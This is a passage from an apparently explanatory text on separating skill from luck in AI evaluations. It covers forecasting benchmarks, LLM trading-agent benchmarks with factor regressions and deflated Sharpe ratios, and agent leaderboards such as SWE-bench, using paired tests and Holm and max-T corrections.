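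Suppose A scores 0.10 on question 1 and 0.30 on question 2, while B scores 0.25 on question 2 and 0.35 on question 3, with lower scores being better. A has the better average, 0.20 compared with 0.30, but B did better on question 2, the only one they both answered.

A two-way fixed effects model corrects for this by fitting

score = forecaster effect + question effect + noise

Here it puts B ahead by 0.05. That estimate depends only on question 2, because the question effects absorb the scores on the other two. In a larger set, two forecasters who share no questions can still be compared through others who share questions with both, but each link adds error.

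ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses this model for questions generated from data series such as share prices. It also takes questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the difficulty of these questions is the market's own Brier score. An agent's adjusted score is its Brier score minus the difficulty, so a negative score means the agent beat the market.

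In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) re-analyzed 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts and found that this correction can make an agent look better than it is if it is given more uncertain questions. The average forecaster's score relative to the market is about 0.035 better when the price is near 50% than when it is near 0 or 100%. For strong forecasters the difference is only 0.013, and adjusting for it barely changed the superforecasters' score.

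ForecastBench publishes its results as a Brier Index. To compute it, ForecastBench adds the average difficulty back to the adjusted score, takes the square root, subtracts that from 1 and multiplies by 100. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets about 50. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the average difficulty rose as new questions resolved. Their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed. Index values from different dates therefore can't be compared.

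### The edge over the market price

*Beyond Brier* notes that subtracting the market's score doesn't change the ranking of agents that answered the same questions. It does make zero a meaningful baseline, because an agent that copies the market price then scores exactly zero.

The variance formula for two forecasters also applies here, with the market as one of them. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use it to calculate how many questions a one-sided 5% test needs to detect an edge 80% of the time. They assume even odds and a typical disagreement with the price of 0.15:

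| True edge | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

The estimate of about 350 questions assumes an edge of 0.02, which is optimistic for most agents. An agent that differs from the market price by 0.15 would have an edge of 0.0225 if its probabilities were exactly right, so to reach 0.02 its probabilities must be nearly exact whenever it disagrees with the price. An agent whose probabilities are exactly right but differ from the price by only 0.05 has an edge of 0.0025 and needs about 2,500 questions.

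The price also has to be one the agent could have seen. ForecastBench shows forecasters a price that is ten days old but measures difficulty by the price on the day forecasts are due. Dominus found that the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, so copying the price in the prompt gets an adjusted score slightly worse than zero. Copying would have scored 70.9 on the index in August, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better.

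### How many published gaps hold

The table counts how many gaps between neighbours exceed their 95% margin. The margin for a gap is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared margins, which assumes the scores are independent. Paired intervals would probably be narrower, but the published tables don't include them.

| Ranking | Neighbouring gaps | Gaps that hold |
|---|---|---|
| Prophet Arena, five featured models | 4 | 1 |
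| Metaculus spring 2026, top 12 models with the same prompt | 11 | 0 |
| Metaculus spring 2026, top 10 bots | 9 | 0 |
| Metaculus spring 2026, top 20 people and bots | 19 | 0 |

In Prophet Arena, the five models that Yang and colleagues feature have Brier scores between 0.184 and 0.219. Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead over last-placed Llama 4 Scout is the only gap between neighbouring models that is large enough to distinguish from luck. GPT-5 is clearly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, two places below it, but its leads over Grok 4 (0.005) and the market (0.003) are too small to distinguish from luck. Even a paired comparison might not settle whether GPT-5 is better than Grok 4. If the two typically differ by 0.1, the δ/√N test requires a gap of about 0.0054, slightly more than the observed 0.005.

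The order of the five stayed the same when Yang and colleagues reduced the share of sports questions. The smaller sets reused events from the original one, so this is weaker support than the same result on new events would be.

Sports make up 76% of the events, which may also be why the scores are so close together. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* cites a sports analysis in which the market beat a forecast of 50% for every event by only 0.04. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where most questions are about other subjects, the best human forecasters beat a simple baseline by 0.13.

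On ForecastBench, superforecasters led the best model by 0.02 in October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. By July 2026 the lead was no longer clear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares four leading entries with the superforecasters and gives one-sided p-values: 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these differences is statistically significant at the 5% level. The superforecasters still ranked first overall that month, with an index of 69.3, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range* by Lightning Rod, which has its own entry on the leaderboard.

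On market questions alone, Cassi's system had moved ahead of the superforecasters in Dominus's August figures. It beat the market by 0.0220, while the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173. The difference of 0.0047 has a margin of error of about ±0.024, five times its size.

More AI forecasts can't narrow that margin much, because the 39 superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved. Even if an AI system's score were known exactly, it would have to differ from theirs by about 0.017 to be distinguishable. Those 57 questions also count for half of the superforecasters' overall score, and 521 data-series questions count for the other half. The Institute planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

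Dominus tested 527 leaderboard entries against the market price and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both did significantly better than the market price.

Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start. But the Institute singled out Cassi's system because it already ranked high on the same board, so selection still makes its p-value too low. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* made a similar point about the human mark: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Good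 Judgment has an interest in this claim because it sells superforecasters' services, but Aldous's simulations support it.

Metaculus runs tournaments for AI bots and compares the best of them with ten professional forecasters. It picks the bot team on one set of questions and tests it on another, so luck in the selection doesn't inflate the team's score. For each question, Metaculus divides the probability that the bot team gave to the actual outcome by the probability that the professionals gave it, then multiplies the logarithm of that ratio by 100. The team's score is the average over all questions, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

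| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Do the Pros clearly lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.0 | No |

The first five rows come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The last comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and its interval is calculated from the reported p-value of 0.935. Between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, the bots gained almost 19 points on the Pros. This is about four standard errors, so the gain is very unlikely to be luck. The latest result doesn't establish that the two teams are equal. A score of 6 would mean that one team typically gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.53 when the other gave it 0.50.

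Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament that people and bots enter together. The ForecastBench intervals are consistent with "equal" but don't establish "beat". The Cup standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) have a bot in first place on August 20, with 661 points to a human's 621, but they don't include intervals. De Neufville works with a company that enters bots.

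People still tend to rank higher individually. Nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in spring 2026, and four did in the summer. But in spring the best Pro led the best bot by only 4.8 points, with a margin of about ±8.8. The Pros could also read each other's forecasts and comments, so nine high finishes are much weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be.

Metaculus also ran 65 bots that differed mainly in their language model. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning came first with 11.3 points, but even its lead over the twelfth bot, which scored 5.9, is within the margin of error. Pooled results give clearer evidence about reasoning effort, since the higher setting scored better in all eight pairs where the same model ran at two settings. If the pairs were independent, this would happen by luck once in 256 times, but they shared the same questions.

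The order of the best bots is just as uncertain, but reaching the top group is not mostly luck. Six of the top ten bots on the 198 bot-only questions in spring were also among the top ten bots on the 99 questions shared with the Pros. With 173 bots in the tournament, chance alone would produce an overlap of less than one bot on average.

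## Separating stock-picking skill from market luck in trading agents

A trading agent produces one return in a season, while a forecasting agent can answer hundreds of questions in the same time. Nobody can replay the market to see what else might have happened. Stocks also tend to rise and fall together, so an agent that buys almost anything in a rising market will make money.

Daily returns help measure how closely an agent follows the market, but only a longer history narrows the uncertainty about its average return. Ignoring compounding, the average daily return is the total return divided by the number of days, so recording returns more often over the same period doesn't make the estimate more precise. A large number of trades can also make results look more certain than they are. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, found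 that error bars calculated as if each position were independent were about 2.5 times too narrow, because positions opened on the same day depend on the same market moves.

### Market exposure, factors and alpha

The usual remedy is a regression that compares the agent with the market, period by period:

agent's return − T-bill return = alpha + beta × (market's return − T-bill return) + error

T-bills are short-term US government debt and carry almost no risk. Beta is the agent's market exposure, so an agent with a beta of 0.5 tends to gain or lose half as much as the market. Alpha is the average return left over after subtracting the T-bill return and the part explained by market exposure.

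Suppose T-bills pay 1% a quarter, and the market and the agent beat them by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Quarter | Market | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | +4 |
| 2 | −4 | −2 |
| 3 | +6 | +3 |
| 4 | +2 | +1 |
| Average | +3 | +1.5 |

Ignoring compounding, the agent returned 10% for the year, made up of the 4% T-bill return and 6% above it. Its return above T-bills was half the market's in every quarter, so its beta is 0.5 and its quarterly alpha is 1.5% − 0.5 × 3% = 0. Anyone could have earned the same 10% by keeping half their money in an index fund and half in T-bills. If the agent had earned one percentage point more in every quarter, its beta would still be 0.5, but its alpha would be 4% a year.

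Agents can also favor investing styles that do well or badly for years at a time. A factor is the return on one such style, for example the return of fast-growing companies minus that of the whole market. The regression gets an extra term for each factor, and alpha is the return left after accounting for all of them.

Subtracting factor returns reduces luck much as correcting for the cards does in poker, but it also changes what the score measures. A card correction averages zero, whereas a factor may have a positive average return that nobody knows exactly. An agent may have been wise to hold more stocks, yet the regression attributes the gain to the market. Alpha also depends on which factors the regression includes. If it omits growth, an agent that simply favours growth companies will appear to have alpha when those companies do well.

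### 91 runs in three markets

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) applied this method to six models on the rta-bench-1 benchmark, published in November 2026. The benchmark replays the US stock market's rise from January to November 2026, its 2022 decline, and its crash and rebound in 2020. After every fifth trading day, the agent sees prices, news and its portfolio, and can trade shares in 56 large companies. Its orders fill at the next morning's prices, and trading costs are deducted. The regression's four factors are the market, company size, growth and momentum (recent winners minus recent losers).

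The table averages the 48 runs in which aliases hid the companies' names and the dates, and excludes the other 43 runs, which showed them. All figures except beta are percentages.

| Model | 2026 return | 2026 beta | 2026 alpha, per year | 2022 return | 2020 return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1 | 0.59 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8 | 0.35 | 3.5 | −3.7 | 0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.59 | −1.2 | −5.3 | 16.9 |
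| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3 | 0.70 | −1.6 | −8.4 | 13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4 | 0.23 | −3.2 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | 0.19 | −8.7 | −1.6 | 10.6 |
| S&P 500 fund | 12.1 | 1 | 0 | −18.6 | 17.2 |

Every model beat the index by at least 10 points in 2022, mainly because the agents kept more than half their money out of stocks. GPT-5.6 Luna beat it by 15 points that year, but its alpha was −3.0%.

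Two runs of one model that differed only in the seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the gap between the best and worst models of 2026 was 8.7 points. Repeating a run with the same seed after small code changes gave a similar difference of 5.4 points. Luna's six runs in the 2026 column ranged from 1.5% to 16.1%, so a single run could have ranked it anywhere from first to fifth.

If returns are roughly normal, an average difference of 5.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points between runs. Sonnet's 2026 figure comes from one run and Llama's from three, so the gap between them has a standard error of about 5.3 points. These results therefore don't clearly separate even the best and worst models.

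None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, market and style exposures made up 78% of the return, measured as the sum of the absolute values of its components.

### Swapping each trade for a random one

A run contains up to a few hundred trades, which offer another way to look for skill. Nobody can calculate a trade's regret, since that would require the true odds of every price move, but an evaluator can compare the trade with others the agent could have made. Wang's random-swap test works as follows:

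1. Score each purchase by how much the stock beat the S&P 500 fund over the next five trading days. For a sale, reverse the sign.
2. Replace the stock with a random other one from the same sector, keeping the day and the direction of the trade.
3. Do this for every trade in the run and average the new scores.
4. Repeat 1,000 times to get the range of averages that random picks would have produced.
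5. Find the percentile of the agent's real average within that range. Without skill, it should average 50 over many runs.

Suppose an agent buys a bank stock that beats the index by 2% over the next five days, while three other bank stocks beat it by 1%, 2.5% and 3%. The trade looks good against the index, but two of the three alternatives did better.

The agents' average percentile was 54. If the 91 runs were independent, the standard error would be about 3, but the real uncertainty is larger because many of the runs cover the same days. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, so there was no clear tendency toward good picks. A second version kept each portfolio's daily weights but replaced its holdings with other stocks 200 times. The average percentile was 48 when the replacements came from the same sector and 55 when they came from any sector.

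After 20 trading days, the stocks the agents bought had beaten the index by 1.01% on average, which is 2.8 standard errors above zero. On its own, that would look like skill, but the stocks they sold had also beaten the index, by 0.94%. The benchmark's list consists of today's largest companies. They had to do well to become so large, so almost any choice from the list tends to look good in earlier years.

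The swap test doesn't reward choosing the right sector or the right day, because every random alternative has the same sector and day. Stocks within a sector also differ in beta, so an agent that prefers higher-beta ones will score well when the market rises. The regression accounts for these differences in beta, and the two methods lead to the same conclusion here.

### How much skill could have gone unseen

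A single run's alpha has a standard error of about 7.2% a year, so the measured alpha would have to exceed 14% to be statistically significant. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the true alpha would have to be about 20%. An alpha of 2% a year would be valuable to any investor, but detecting it would take about 100 years of trading at this level of noise.

Pooling the runs helps, and the interval for the average alpha contains almost no positive values. But the interval is probably too narrow, because Wang resampled the 18 combinations of model and period as if they were independent. The six models chose from the same 56 stocks on the same days, so much of the luck in their results is shared. More seeds would average out the agents' own randomness but wouldn't add a fourth market period.

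The six models were also small to mid-size, and each made its decisions from a single prompt without tools. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Ten agents used research tools to trade the 300 stocks of a major Chinese index from January 2024 to April 2026. They saw only prices and trading volumes, with names and dates hidden. The last column is the part of the return that market and style exposures don't explain, added up over the whole period.

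| Model | Return (%) | Selection alpha (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3 | −7.4 |
| *Index* | 36.9 | – |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3 | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4 | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6 | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2 | −77.8 |

Five agents beat the index, but only one had a positive alpha, and it was close to zero. GPT-5.5 fell from second on return to sixth on alpha. Part of that drop may come from how the paper combines seeds, since it reports median returns but average alphas.

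The paper gives no standard errors for these alphas. If they are as noisy per year as Wang's, a gap between two agents would need to be about 29 points to be distinguishable from noise. By that rough guide, the six agents with the highest alphas can't be reliably ranked against each other, and the other four are clearly worse than Claude. Those four also traded far more heavily than the rest. Larger models therefore don't seem to solve the problem, at least with price data alone. *Quant-Arena* (2026) had models write complete strategies for Chinese stocks and tested them on held-out data from 2024. None of the strategies beat an equal-weight portfolio of the market.

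### What the live arenas show

None of these corrections removes the error caused by leaked future news. In Wang's example, a simple rule that trades on company headlines earned 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date, which let it trade at the 4 p.m. price on news published that evening. With the correct publication times, it lost 0.07%. The false profit would be mistaken for alpha. Live arenas avoid this leak because future news doesn't exist yet, but they still have only one market history.

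*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng et al., 2025) presents Agent Market Arena, which ran four agent designs with five models each in August and September 2025. Every agent traded Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ether. Only 23 of the 80 combinations of design, model and asset beat buying and holding the asset. Even before any correction for luck, this contradicts the paper's conclusion that agents "consistently outperform simple buy & hold strategies". Of those 23 combinations, 16 were on BioMarin, the only asset that fell. Tesla rose 46.9%, more than any agent earned trading it.

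The paper's second claim is that the agent's design matters more than the model. One design produced identical results with all five models, which makes the choice of model look unimportant. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, also identify this as a limit on what the comparison can show. With another design, the return on Tesla ranged from −38.7% to +21.9% depending on the model. Each combination of design and model has only one two-month result, which isn't enough to determine whether design or model matters more.

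*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models for 50 trading days in the autumn of 2025. All 21 made money on US stocks, returning 1.8% to 6.3% before fees. The results include no index for comparison and no alpha, so they don't show that any model beat the market.

LiveTradeBench's ranking may be entirely luck. Its 21 returns have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, while the variation between runs in rta-bench-1 would be about 2.1 points when scaled to 50 days. LiveTradeBench's agents may vary less between runs, but the paper reports only one result per model.

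This also weakens the finding that general ability doesn't help in trading. The correlation between the models' scores on a popular chatbot ranking and their stock returns was 0.05. If the returns are mostly luck, they will correlate weakly with everything, including real trading skill.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the agents were guessing at random, by replacing each day's portfolio with the one from several days earlier. On the prediction market Polymarket, the delay lowered returns by about 2%, which suggests that the agents responded to news there, but only four of the 21 models made money. On stocks, a two-day delay slightly improved returns. For longer delays, the formula drops days from both ends of the test, so in a rising market the total return falls even for a portfolio that never changes.

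The claim that models have different portfolio styles is better supported. GPT-5 spread its money widely and kept little cash, while Llama 4 Scout kept more than 20% in cash. Evaluators can observe these differences directly every day, whatever the market does.

A newer arena, *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai et al., 2026), audits agents' decisions as well as their returns. It ran 13 models on Chinese stocks and found at least one problem at 73% of the 1,070 points where an agent traded, most often a lack of supporting evidence. Such an audit can help someone decide whether to trust an agent with money, but a well-documented trade can still be a bad one.

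The largest live record comes from Barton and colleagues, who run two cryptocurrency platforms where users set up their own agents. On the newer one, where most accounts traded simulated money at live prices, 15% of the agents active in one August week made money, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders. Agents' ranks in one period had a correlation of 0.02 with their ranks in the next, so past winners were no more likely than other agents to win again. Agents with identical prompt templates ended about $3,500 apart. A company that runs a trading platform has little reason to exaggerate such poor results.

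### Fama and French's simulation of luck

If enough agents trade, some will have impressive records by luck. Suppose 20 agents have no skill and independent luck, and their alphas have a standard error of 7.2% a year. The best of them will show an alpha of about 13% on average. The economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French addressed this problem in 2010 with a simulation of mutual funds. The same procedure works for agents:

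1. Run the factor regression for every agent. Record its alpha and its t-statistic, which is alpha divided by its standard error.
2. Subtract each agent's alpha from its returns. This creates a world in which nobody has skill but the returns vary as they really did.
3. Draw months at random, with replacement, until the simulated history is as long as the real one. For each month drawn, use the factor returns and every agent's return from that month.
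4. Rerun the regressions on the simulated history and sort the t-statistics.
5. Repeat thousands of times, then compare the real best agent with the simulated best, the real second with the simulated second, and so on.

If the real leaders are well above the simulated ones, some of them probably have skill. With a year or less of data, the evaluator can draw blocks of consecutive days instead of months.

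Drawing whole months preserves the luck that agents share. If many of them own the same stock and it jumps, they all gain together, and the simulation has to reproduce that. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) compared Fama and French's procedure, which preserves these links, with an earlier one that doesn't, and found that the earlier one gives narrower intervals. The earlier method found that 95% of UK fund managers failed to beat luck before fees, while Fama and French's found that all of them failed. Fama and French found little evidence of skill among more than 5,000 US funds.

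In a set of notes, the economist Cochrane compares the spread between funds with the spread expected from luck, as in the league-table calculation. The same comparison for rta-bench-1 uses t-statistics, whose typical size (root mean square) should be about 1 without skill. Across the 91 runs it is about 0.75, so there is no extra spread for skill to explain. This is only a rough check, because the runs overlap too much for a strict test.

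### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Developers often try many versions of one agent and publish the best. The deflated Sharpe ratio, from Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, corrects for that choice. The ordinary Sharpe ratio (SR) is the average return above T-bills divided by the standard deviation of those returns. The first step is to calculate the best ratio that luck would be expected to produce in N independent trials:

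SR₀ = s × [0.423 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2.718N))]

Here s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard errors. The deflated ratio is then

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1)/√(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²)]

where T is the number of returns. Skewness and kurtosis describe the shape of their distribution and are 0 and 3 for normal returns. A strategy with many small gains and a few huge losses has negative skewness, which makes its Sharpe ratio less certain. The result is a probability, and values near 1 are good evidence that the strategy beats the luckiest of N worthless ones.

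Suppose a developer tests 20 versions for a year of 252 trading days, and the best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.0. With a year of data, luck alone gives annual ratios a standard deviation of about 1, so SR₀ is about 1.9. Dividing both ratios by √252 gives the daily values used in the formula, 0.126 and 0.120. With normal returns, the DSR is 0.54. If the developer had tested only this one version, SR₀ would be zero and the DSR would be 0.98.

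The number of trials, N, is the hardest input to determine. Xu and colleagues give the example of four prompts and three memory settings, with each combination run five times. A developer who picks the version with the best average chooses among 12 versions, while one who picks the best single run chooses among 60 runs. Similar versions also tend to succeed or fail together, so the effective number of independent trials may be smaller than either count.

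The deflated Sharpe ratio doesn't remove the effect of market exposure. In a strong year, an index fund can have a high Sharpe ratio, and so can 20 agents that mostly hold the index. To measure stock picking, an evaluator should subtract the part of each return explained by factor exposure, then apply the formula to what is left.

Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of language-model trading and found that none applied this or any other correction for trying many versions. For FinMem, one of the systems reviewed, the developers chose the risk setting with the highest return in the test period itself. They also ran five repeated trials, but repeating the trials doesn't remove the bias from choosing the setting this way.

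## Checking a published agent leaderboard

Someone reading a leaderboard usually can't rerun the agents, but some benchmarks publish every agent's result on every task. These logs are enough to check how much of the ranking luck could explain:

1. State what the score estimates, including the tasks, the grader and the number of attempts. Set aside any pair of agents that ran under different conditions.
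2. Match the agents' results task by task and calculate the paired differences.
3. Calculate an interval for each difference, grouping related tasks such as bugs from one repository.
4. Correct for the number of pairs.
5. Group the agents into tiers.
6. Repeat the analysis with a different mix of tasks and, if the data allow, a different grader.

The steps draw on two re-analyses, *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, September 2026) and *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, November 2026).

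### Check that the agents are comparable

No test on the scores can detect that one agent had better inputs. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven published systems that write biomedical literature reviews. A conventional analysis, corrected for the number of pairs, found a clear winner in 14 of the 21 pairs. But only the top-ranked system had received the reference list of the review it was trying to match. Requiring matched inputs and the same underlying model ruled out 11 pairs, including 7 of the 14 with a clear winner.

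They also give an example of how unequal inputs can reverse a comparison. Suppose writing module A scores 0.8 times the share of relevant papers it receives, and module B scores 0.5 times that share. If A's search tool finds 20% of the papers and B's finds 40%, A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.20. B's system is better as a whole, but A is the better writing module, and an evaluator could not discover this by adding more tasks.

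Run settings can matter just as much. On the telecom tasks of tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, Huang found that o4-mini scored from 42.1% to 98.9% depending on which of four modes it ran in. Cost can also change which system is best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate of four comparable systems, but o4-mini is the better choice for a user who would give up slightly more than 5 percentage points of success rate to save a dollar per run.

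### Correct for the number of pairs

Ten agents form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing each pair separately at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average. These would tend to cluster, because one agent's good luck affects all nine of its pairs.

Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false difference to 5%. It starts from each pair's p-value, the probability that two equally good agents would show a gap at least as large as the observed one. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on. At the first p-value above its threshold, the evaluator leaves that pair and all later ones undecided.

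In an earlier example, two agents disagreed on 50 of 500 tasks, and A won 34 of those. An exact test gives p = 0.015, which is good evidence if someone chose that pair in advance. If the pair is instead the strongest result among 45 pairs, p has to be below 0.05/45, or 0.0011. A would then need to win at least 37 of the 50 tasks, for a lead of 4.8 points instead of 3.6.

The max-T correction sets its threshold by shuffling results. Within each task, the evaluator randomly reassigns the results among the agents, which removes any real difference between agents but keeps the difficulty of the tasks. The evaluator then calculates the gap between every pair of agents, in standard errors, and records the largest. After thousands of shuffles, the 95th percentile of these largest gaps is the threshold for the real data. For ten equally good agents, it is about 3.2 standard errors, compared with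 1.96 for a single pair. In the step-down version, the evaluator sets aside the pairs whose gaps exceed the threshold and repeats the calculation for the rest, which lowers the threshold.

Some papers use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is more lenient. It is meant to keep the share of declared differences that are false to an average of at most 5%. With m pairs, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and declares a difference for the k pairs with the smallest p-values. If three pairs have p-values of 0.001, 0.03 and 0.04, Holm declares only the first different, because 0.03 is above 0.05/2, while Benjamini–Hochberg declares all three different, because 0.04 is below 0.05. Benjamini–Hochberg is a reasonable choice for surveying many pairs, but Holm or max-T is better for a reader who plans to rely on one particular gap.

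### Group the agents into tiers

As in the poker rankings, a new tier starts whenever an agent is significantly worse than the current tier's leader. Sorting ten ranked agents into tiers this way takes only nine comparisons, but the multiple-comparison correction should still cover all 45 pairs, because each leader holds its place partly through luck. In simulations by Dong and colleagues with ten equal agents, max-T over all pairs produced a false split 3 to 6% of the time, compared with 11 to 24% when Holm was applied only to the nine comparisons.

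The evaluator can also give each agent a range of possible ranks. With K agents, the range is

from 1 + (number of agents shown to be better) to K − (number of agents shown to be worse)

If two of ten agents are each clearly better than the other eight, each of those two gets a rank range of 1–2 and each of the others gets 3–10. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) explains that ranges corrected for all pairwise comparisons remain valid even if the reader chooses which agents to look at after seeing the ranking. Ranges calculated separately for each agent are narrower but don't have this guarantee.

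The corrections work only if the standard errors are right. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated eight equally good agents on 400 tasks from 40 repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between agents 18.8% of the time.

Agents in the same tier aren't necessarily equal. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, compared 34 sets of results on a 48-task version of SWE-bench Verified and could not separate 40% of the pairs. But only 5% of all pairs had 90% intervals that ruled out a gap of more than 10 points. More data can separate agents only if they truly differ. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proves that, given enough data, its rank interval for an agent stays within the ranks of that agent's true tier.

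### Why the top score is too high

The top agent in a ranking has probably had good luck, because luck helped put it there. If N equally good agents have independent luck with standard deviation s, the best score exceeds their true skill by an average of 1.54s for N = 10 and 2.25s for N = 50.

For the SWE-bench Verified top ten, s, the standard error of one agent's score, is probably about 1.1 points. Dong and colleagues' test detects a true gap of about 6.3 points 80% of the time. That gap is about 4 standard errors (3.2 for the significance threshold and 0.84 for the power), so the standard error of a gap is about 1.6 points, and dividing by √2 gives s. If the ten agents were equally good, the leader's score would be about 1.7 points too high on average, and the gap between first and tenth would average about 3.4 points, compared with the actual gap of 3.6.

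*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows that the upward bias in the winner's score is largest when the agents are equally good and disappears as data accumulate if one agent is truly the best. Correcting for multiple pairwise comparisons doesn't remove the bias, because it changes which gaps count as significant but not the scores. Shrinkage reduces the bias, and testing the winner on new tasks gives a score without it.

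### Three leaderboards where neighbours are tied

Dong and colleagues applied these methods to SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) and OSWorld-Verified (desktop tasks). On each of the first two, none of the 45 pairs in the top ten differed significantly after Holm's correction, and the top ten formed a single tier. OSWorld-Verified had two tiers, with two agents ahead of the rest, but only seven of its top ten had the task-by-task data needed for the test.

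The test can detect larger differences. When Dong and colleagues applied it to ten real SWE-bench entries spaced about 5.7 points apart, it put each in its own tier. But neighbours in the current top ten differ by at most 1.4 points. In September 2024, the top ten spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers.

The grouping of the top ten SWE-bench agents into a single tier is uncertain, because they split into two tiers in 59% of random resamples of the tasks. That figure probably overstates the uncertainty, since each resampled gap includes luck from both the original tasks and the resampling.

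The ties arise partly because many tasks don't separate the leading agents. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), these agents all solve the same 285 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks and all fail the same 51, which leaves 164 that can affect their order. The paper also found that one model's score could vary by up to 29.8 points depending on its scaffold, more than the spread of the top 30.

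### Change the mix of tasks

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks unevenly from 12 repositories. Huang recalculated the scores of all 134 submissions with equal weight on each repository, which changed scores by up to 12 points. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code had a raw score of 78.8%, just below the 79.2% of Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus. With equal weights, TRAE led 78.0% to 76.8%. The intervals around these two scores are each about 15 points wide, so the reversal is weak evidence that either agent is better.

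Huang then tested the 45 pairs in the top ten, requiring an interval that excluded zero and a gap of at least 2 points. With a separate 95% interval for each pair, 5 pairs had a stable winner, 1 depended on the weighting and 39 were unresolved. With intervals corrected for all 45 pairs, none was resolved. Even the five stable pairs are weak evidence of a difference in skill, because ten equally good agents would produce about two intervals that exclude zero by chance and could easily produce several.

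Because the 45 pairs share agents, they don't provide 45 independent pieces of evidence about how closely matched leading agents tend to be. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (Huang, 2026) found that intervals for the overall proportion of near-ties on SWE-bench were more than twice as wide once they accounted for this overlap.

A reader can also calculate how much the task mix would have to change to reverse a gap. Suppose A leads by 10 points on repository 1, which has 60% of the tasks, and trails by 10 points on repository 2, which has the other 40%. A's overall lead is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from repository 1 to repository 2 would eliminate that lead. If A led on both repositories, it would lead overall under any weighting.

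### Change the grader

SWE-bench accepts a patch (a proposed code change) if it passes the task's tests, but some incorrect patches pass too. *SWE-ABS* (2026) wrote stronger tests, which rejected at least one previously accepted patch for 251 of the 500 tasks. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 points.

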